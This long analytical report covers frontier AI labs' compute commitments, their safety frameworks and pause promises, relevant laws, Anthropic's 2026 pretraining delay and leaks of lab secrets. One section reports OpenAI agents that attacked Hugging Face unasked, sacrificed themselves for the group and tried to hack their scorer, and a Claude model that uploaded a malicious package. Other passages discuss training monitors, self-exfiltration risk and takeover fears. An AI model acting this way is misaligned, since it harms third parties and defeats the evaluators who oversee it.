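Recent investors in AI labs have written funding stages into their contracts. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to 40 billion dollars in OpenAI, but could halve the amount if OpenAI had not reorganised its business by the end of the year. That September the chipmaker Nvidia announced a non-binding plan to invest up to 100 billion dollars in OpenAI, providing part of the money each time OpenAI brought another gigawatt of computing capacity into use. In April 2026 Amazon committed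 a further 25 billion dollars to Anthropic and paid 5 billion upfront, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure, and Nvidia's concerned building data centres. An investor could also make a payment depend on an outside safety audit. Nvidia's plan would have rewarded OpenAI for expanding quickly, regardless of what the company learned about its models.

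Labs also must reserve computing power years before they know which models they will train on it. By November 2026, Anthropic had purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, as 凤凰网 reports, and must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the machines.

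Some of the commitments are more flexible. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports 213.8 billion in commitments that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone can terminate. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX for about 3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end that arrangement.

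Fixed contracts make it more expensive to postpone a run. Obligations of 70.7 billion dollars a year come to about 194 million a day, and Anthropic would owe most of this even if it trained nothing. While it waited, it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so it would not lose the whole amount. Anthropic has plenty of use for the chips, since it said in its filing that it wanted more capacity than its partners were willing to provide. But it would still give up whatever advantage it expected from having the new model sooner.

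Money does not currently limit Anthropic. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses the company as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand in October at $131 billion, so the company could afford to leave some chips idle.

Anthropic has told investors not to expect it to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company would pace its development only together with the rest of the industry, and its central business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to carry out this plan.

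## What must be in place before training may begin?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to get permission before it starts a large training run. The labs have written their own rules, but most of these depend on what a model can already do, so they take effect only once there is a model to test. Anthropic came closest to a check on training itself by promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

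The evidence here is mainly the text of the rules. It shows what each lab promised, but not whether the lab would keep a promise that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The labs' own rules

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

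Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to assess anything before training. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them.

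| Policy | Trigger | Required protection | Who decides | If the protection is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | A model reaches a dangerous level of ability, or one in training catches up with such a model | The matching level of Anthropic's own security standard | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Pause training |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Ability thresholds remain, but none by itself forces a pause | Goals that Anthropic publishes and reports on | Anthropic's leadership, with some outside review | Anthropic may pause |
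| OpenAI, 2023 | A model reaches "high" or "critical" risk, or staff forecast that it will | Security against theft at "high"; safeguards that bring "critical" down to "high" | Chief executive; the board can overrule | Stop developing a "critical" model, except to make it safer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | A list of security controls at "High"; stronger safeguards during development at "Critical" | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | Halt development at "Critical" |
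| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Tests warn that a model is close to a critical capability | A recommended security level | Internal safety councils | Put development or release on hold, or add other measures |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it said the rules implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

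Anthropic had to test its models often enough to know when to pause. It promised to test them every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to include a safety margin, so that a model that passed would still be safe with six times as much effective computing power. A model would be tested again before it had grown sixfold, so it could not become dangerous between tests as long as the margin was real.

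In its notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists the failings it found in October 2024, after the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal at the time. But stopping a run before a model becomes dangerous requires forecasting dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 shows that some abilities are hard to forecast.

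The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months and added a rule about training further models. If one model required the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic did not yet meet it, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability. It would compare models in pretraining with the first one and pause any that matched its ability. This rule would usually stop a run midway, because the comparison requires a partly trained model.

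Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But this version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor, and released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard eight days later. The timing suggests that Anthropic would have had trouble meeting the old standard.

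Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version replaces fixed requirements with the roadmap and industry recommendations mentioned earlier, regular "Risk Reports" on the company's models, and an appendix on competitors. TIME magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

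In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification adds no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to. But a later version of the policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

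Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to PC Gamer's headline, the reason was that pausing alone is "basically pointless" while everybody else races ahead. This argument has some merit, because a careful lab that stops may hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic could have foreseen the problem in 2023, and its earlier policy already let it lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards.

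Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. Others felt misled, and in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but the text published in 2025 supports the same reading.

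### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed OpenAI to stop a training run based on a forecast, before the model became dangerous. In one worked example, staff discover a much better way of prompting models and forecast that a new model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that bring the risk back down to "high".

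If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach "high" risk, it also had to tighten its security by the time the model reached that level. It suggested that this might mean restricting "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights" to a short list of named people. These restrictions would depend on the model's capabilities rather than on what a rival could copy. The proposal predates the reports of the Strawberry tent, although the accounts of that project don't mention the framework.

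OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version requires security controls while OpenAI develops a model with High capability, and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the standard down. A stricter passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework did not describe those safeguards, and a critique published at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

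The rewrite also lowered the critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised the one for AI research. In 2023 a model counted as critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 definition requires this only across many well-protected critical systems. In AI research, the 2023 example of a critical ability was finding and confirming, without human help, a method that doubles training efficiency. Since 2025 a model must either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a whole generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months, so a single important discovery no longer counts.

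A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations under the framework, but the company's leadership appoints the group and can decide without it. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

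The Critical rule was first applied to a real model on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model called Astra. The company required stricter isolation, stronger protection of the weights and constant monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet these requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published when the model came out as GPT-6 Astra, adds that the company encrypted the copies of the model saved during training.

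OpenAI therefore applied "halt further development" to each piece of work separately rather than to the whole model. The text allows this, since the company had by then specified its controls. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within the same few weeks. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, 11 days after it became unable to rule out a Critical rating.

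Some of the new rules are more precise than anything in the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Automated systems must monitor all reinforcement learning that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the systems detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the training it covers.

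OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. The proposal would be a real check during training, but it doesn't mention pretraining, possibly because a model at that stage can't yet use tools to attack anything. Its weights are already worth stealing, though, and a safety document about the model's behaviour wouldn't protect them.

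OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also starts with containing models in isolated environments during research and leaves most protection against outside users until release.

### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind defined dangerous abilities in advance as "Critical Capability Levels". In 2024 it aimed to test its models each time effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model came close to a critical level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other measures, such as more precise tests. Because it could take those measures instead of pausing, its promise was weaker than Anthropic's.

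In February 2025 Google DeepMind linked its security levels to RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The scale makes these levels easier for outsiders to understand than Anthropic's ASL-3. But Google DeepMind called some of them recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security does little for society if others leave equally capable models unprotected. That argument is stronger for misuse than for commercial theft, since a company benefits from its own strong security.

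Version 3 (September 2025) extended the company's safety reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's concern about internal deployments with a "significant risk of the model undermining human control". These internal reviews still come after training, or at least after the first usable version of the model.

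### What the law requires

The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs before they began. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about planned training of very large models, how they would protect the training process and the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order did not let officials forbid a run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would cover plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the department never completed its rule.

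| Rule | When it starts to apply | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | When a company plans a run above 10²⁶ operations | Report the plans and the security around them |
| EU AI Act | When a company knows that its model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| EU code of practice | During development, with a full report due by release | Protect the weights, manage risks and describe the safeguards |
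| California's SB 53, safety plan | When a large company starts training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a plan and follow it |
| California's SB 53, model report | At release | Publish a report on the model |

Operations are the individual calculations of a training run. Suppose a frontier lab uses 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-4.5, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 2.4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so the run passes the European threshold in about five days and the Californian one in 48. The lab knows this when it books the chips, so the Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins. The two-week period can therefore end before the run starts. This is the clearest duty now in force that applies before training, and it requires developers to give notice but not to wait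 for an answer.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must guard against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or commit sabotage, and must describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and serious security breaches, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

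Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety plan. The plan must cover how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover catastrophic risks from models used only internally. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply by publishing a plan with weak security and following it.

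SB 53 also does little to reveal thefts of model weights. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a lab could lose the weights of an unreleased model without having to report the theft under this law.

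A company that breaks its own plan under SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, about the cost of eight hours on the GPT-4.5 cluster by the earlier estimate. Under the EU AI Act, the fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Only the European fine is large enough to influence a decision about a half-billion-dollar run.

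California enforces each company's own plan, so the plan's wording matters. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a document for their legal duties that is separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Breaking a promise in a voluntary framework may therefore not violate the law.

Three major proposals before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to a December 2026 comparison by the publication Transformer, but none is law.

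### How do outsiders rate the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives supporting quotations and reasons for every score.

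Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice used by any of the labs on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. One of the study's co-authors helped design it. A young industry will do badly against standards that airlines developed over decades. The scores are also based on companies' written policies rather than how well they protect anything, so a lab with excellent security and a vague policy would do badly. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for its 2025 policy, which included the promise to pause that it later removed.

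The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not say clearly who could veto a decision. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab should have stopped a run.

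The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, grades the companies more broadly. In July 2025, its panel of experts used 33 indicators, including the frameworks, safety research and treatment of whistleblowers, and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The two assessments use different methods, but both ranked Anthropic first and gave it a poor result.

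Google DeepMind told the Guardian that month that the institute's grades and an earlier SaferAI rating did not take all of its safety work into account. This is a fair objection to ratings based on published documents, but it is hard to check because the company has not published most of the work that the ratings miss.

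## Has a lab ever delayed a training run for safety or security?

Anthropic says it has delayed a training run for safety or security. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is the clearest known case of a frontier lab delaying a large run for either reason. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, so it was not simply following a fixed rule.

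Almost everything known about the delay comes from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and from news reports that repeat it. No outsider has confirmed why the run did not start in November.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models mainly to improve alignment, the work of getting a model to act as its developers intend, and the security of the new model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training the models.

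Amodei denied that a safety or security incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred, had caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run again if needed. The company itself will judge in January whether it has made enough progress.

If the delay was exactly six weeks and ended in January, Anthropic must have planned to start on or after 20 November. If it had planned to start at the beginning of November, the delay was at least two months.

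The security reason fits the timing, since the protection has to be ready before the run starts. The alignment reason is less obvious, because labs do much of the work on a model's behaviour in post-training. Anthropic could have prepared for that during pretraining, though the same people may be needed for both.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 others are now following them, including several of the most senior leaders of the teams that make models more capable. If the transfers are as described, they are a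 real sacrifice, because these people can't work on the next model's abilities at the same time.

Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It could include thousands of trivial flaws, or a few that would have let a thief reach the model weights.

### What continued meanwhile?

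The delay applies only to pretraining one model. Anthropic continued its other research, and the announcement does not rule out small experiments for the postponed model or improvements to models the company has already pretrained.

Some coverage, such as Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistook the six-week delay to pretraining for a delay to a model's release. Amodei also described two delays at later stages, when there was already a model to release or use. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

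Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research can continue. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might become longer.

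The wait probably slows Anthropic's research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one did. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses 2.3 days of progress. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more capable (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). On the same assumption, Anthropic would lose 10 to 15 days of progress.

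### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Many copies of the models worked together as agents, able to act on computer systems as well as answer questions. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the agents also tried to hack the system that was scoring them.

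This description comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay in which Amodei first called for slower progress. He runs a lab that competes with OpenAI, but he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier lab should act as if this attack had happened to it. Gangwar mentions that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

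Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as these, might be able to take over the entire internet. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it.

He had not thought a pause made sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 he thought that even one or two more years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. However, by "pacing" he doesn't mean halting training. In November he still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed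 it could be built safely.

The Hugging Face attack was therefore part of Anthropic's argument for slowing down, though Amodei denies that any incident triggered this delay. These positions are consistent, because a lab can raise its standards after seeing what happened to a competitor without having had a new emergency of its own.

In August, the month after the attack, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security temporarily. The attack may not have been the only cause, because that same month OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. Moving engineers may slow a company's other projects, but it is not evidence that OpenAI postponed a training run.

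### Does six weeks matter?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over China that he describes.

The finished model may be less than six weeks late, though. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate that RAND's researchers use, it falls by about 11 per cent in six weeks. A run that would have taken 120 days would then take about 106, so Anthropic would finish about four weeks late. This assumes that Anthropic keeps finding better methods at the usual rate, which is harder after moving senior researchers to other work.

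METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, losing six weeks of progress is equivalent to losing twelve weeks the year before, which supports Amodei's point. But if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the rest of the year, it would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year.

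The direct financial cost is probably modest. Leaving a cluster of the size assumed earlier for GPT-4.5 idle for six weeks would cost about 120 million dollars, but Anthropic can use its chips for other work. It mainly gives up time against competitors. Six weeks is a real concession in that race, but it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference to safety.

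### Could Anthropic have had another reason?

Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", a safety explanation for something the company wanted to do anyway. Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and wanted its chips for post-training, which would have left a gap before the next large run even without security concerns. Anthropic has not disclosed its training schedule, so nothing published so far rules this out.

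Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception after so public a statement. This is reasonable, since many employees must know whether a run was ready to start in November, and a false claim would be risky for a company that recruits people partly on its reputation for safety. But the risk of exposure does less to prevent exaggeration. If security and the schedule both favoured January, Amodei could truthfully give security as the main reason, and an employee would have little to expose.

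The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. That day the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. They had never closed above $100 before, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a comparison of news coverage. The announcement apparently didn't hurt the share price, as it might have. But a one-day rise can have many causes, and it isn't evidence of why managers chose to delay. Amodei gave no date for their decision, writing only that it was recent.

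Gangwar points out that the announcement came a day after reports that Anthropic would publish research on using its models to break encryption. Anthropic has since published the research and says it has no practical consequences for today's security systems. No source connects the research to the delay.

Amodei openly gives another motive. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", which he wants Congress to put into law. A new Congress meets in January, and Johnson reports that the Democrats' leader in the House has said AI regulation will be a priority. A company that has delayed its own run can argue with more authority for rules on everyone's runs. Such rules would also protect it from falling behind less careful competitors. This motive is compatible with the safety reason, since a company that thought the danger was real would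 want the same rules.

Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to an employee's, so they could in principle check whether the chips, code and data for the run were ready in November and what still had to be fixed. If Anthropic missed the January date because specific security work was unfinished, that would also be better evidence than the announcement.

Critics have objected more to the policy than to the stated reason. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Anthropic's lobbying had undermined regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Germany's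 digital minister, by contrast, said that Europe was still catching up and that slowing down at its expense was not the best idea.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always. His main complaint is about Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front in the hope that other labs will copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages them to race, towards a standard of safety that is still far too low.

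### Delays for other reasons

Training runs and releases often fall behind schedule, and a lab that isn't training its next model may have reasons other than caution. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The next month Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months.

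OpenAI was therefore roughly doing what the letter asked, but there is no sign that it had postponed anything. It had released GPT-4 only weeks before Altman spoke at MIT. In early 2023 the GPT-4.5 team was only beginning to prepare for a larger cluster, so OpenAI was probably still waiting for the machines it needed. Altman's statement reflects OpenAI's schedule and is weak evidence of its view of the risk.

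| Case | What had to wait | Main known reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Fear of misuse |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2023 | A run that was not yet ready to start | Preparation and probably computing capacity |
| OpenAI's Orion, 2024 | A model good enough to release | Poor results and data that was not varied enough |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Access to finished models, for several weeks | US export controls |
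| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | Full release | Government concern about its capabilities |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Internal work without the new safeguards | Possible "Critical" cyber capability |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The start of pretraining | Security of the weights and alignment, according to Anthropic |

The two government interventions that Fortune (2026) describes show that officials can hold up a model even if no law requires permission to train it. But both came after training, which the lab had already paid for.

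Astra is the closest comparison. OpenAI paused work on the model because of its possible capabilities, three months before Anthropic announced its delay. But the model was already in development, and the pause covered only work that did not meet OpenAI's new requirements. One LessWrong commenter wrote, without giving a source, that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn.

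### A limit that labs could check before training

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan needs other labs to agree, whereas Anthropic delayed its run alone.

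Amodei prefers a similar rule. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power labs may use for AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up. This would give labs a reason to improve their safeguards, since doing so could let them move faster.

Altman and Brockman suggested a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called perplexity. It expresses how well a model predicts text and follows directly from the loss:

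perplexity = 2ᴸ

where *L* is the loss in bits per token. In the earlier invented example, the full run was due to end at a loss of 1.2, which is a perplexity of 2.3. On average, the model would be as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely ones. A lower number means a better model.

A limit on loss is attractive because a lab can forecast loss before it pays for the full run. If the labs agreed not to go below a perplexity of 2.5, which is a loss of 1.32, then on the curve in that example the lab would reach the limit with about 4 per cent of the planned computing power. It would therefore know in advance that the 500-million-dollar run was not allowed. The limit would also reflect better training methods, unlike the legal thresholds, which count operations.

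However, the forecast would need to be very accurate. In the same example, a measurement error of 0.05 bits in one small run raised the predicted loss to 1.33, enough to make the forbidden run look permissible. A lab eager to start training would have an incentive to believe the favourable forecast.

A week earlier, on 22 November, OpenAI had released some of the necessary data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which showed how well its base models had predicted its own internal code over the years. This was a notable change from 2023, when OpenAI kept the fitted numbers for GPT-4's scaling law secret, although a competitor couldn't reproduce the results from this history alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from the data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard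 scaling laws, one would have expected a slowdown. METR also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which makes limits based only on computing power look less dependable.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what models can do and is easy to game. A lab could, for instance, make a model worse at predicting the agreed test text without weakening its other abilities.

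Kaplan also warned that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could stop pretraining at the agreed limit and then keep adding abilities, including dangerous ones, in post-training. A perplexity limit could therefore help determine whether a pretraining run may begin, but labs would need separate tests for post-training.

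## How often have the secrets got out?

The public cases since 2022 include a break-in that OpenAI kept quiet for more than a year, a former Google engineer's conviction for theft, a criminal charge against an OpenAI engineer, lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI, and several accidental leaks at Anthropic and suppliers. Most involved documents, code or conversations. The best-known leaks of model weights began with outsiders who had received a copy from the developer.

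The evidence is strongest in the Google case, because a jury heard it and a judge then reviewed the verdict. The break-in at OpenAI became public through two unnamed people. Criminal charges and lawsuits mainly give the accuser's side until a court has tested them.

### The break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

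OpenAI's executives told the staff about the theft in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. By the same account, they kept it from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private person who wasn't working for a foreign government. The public learned of the theft in July 2024, 15 months after the staff did. The published accounts don't cover how OpenAI discovered it.

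If the hacker was a private individual, as the executives believed, the messaging system probably fell short of even RAND's SL2, which is meant to stop one skilled person working for several weeks. If a foreign state was behind the hack, it may have read the discussions, and the FBI had no chance to find out.

At about the same time, OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's design from the public, partly to keep it from competitors. In March 2023 it took ChatGPT offline to fix a bug that had shown some users other people's payment details, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The public heard about the bug within days. Companies often have a legal duty to tell people when they expose personal data, but OpenAI had no similar duty to report the loss of its own methods.

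Digital Trends mentions that OpenAI has added more protection against unauthorised access and a Safety and Security Committee since the attack. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, a year after staff heard about the breach.

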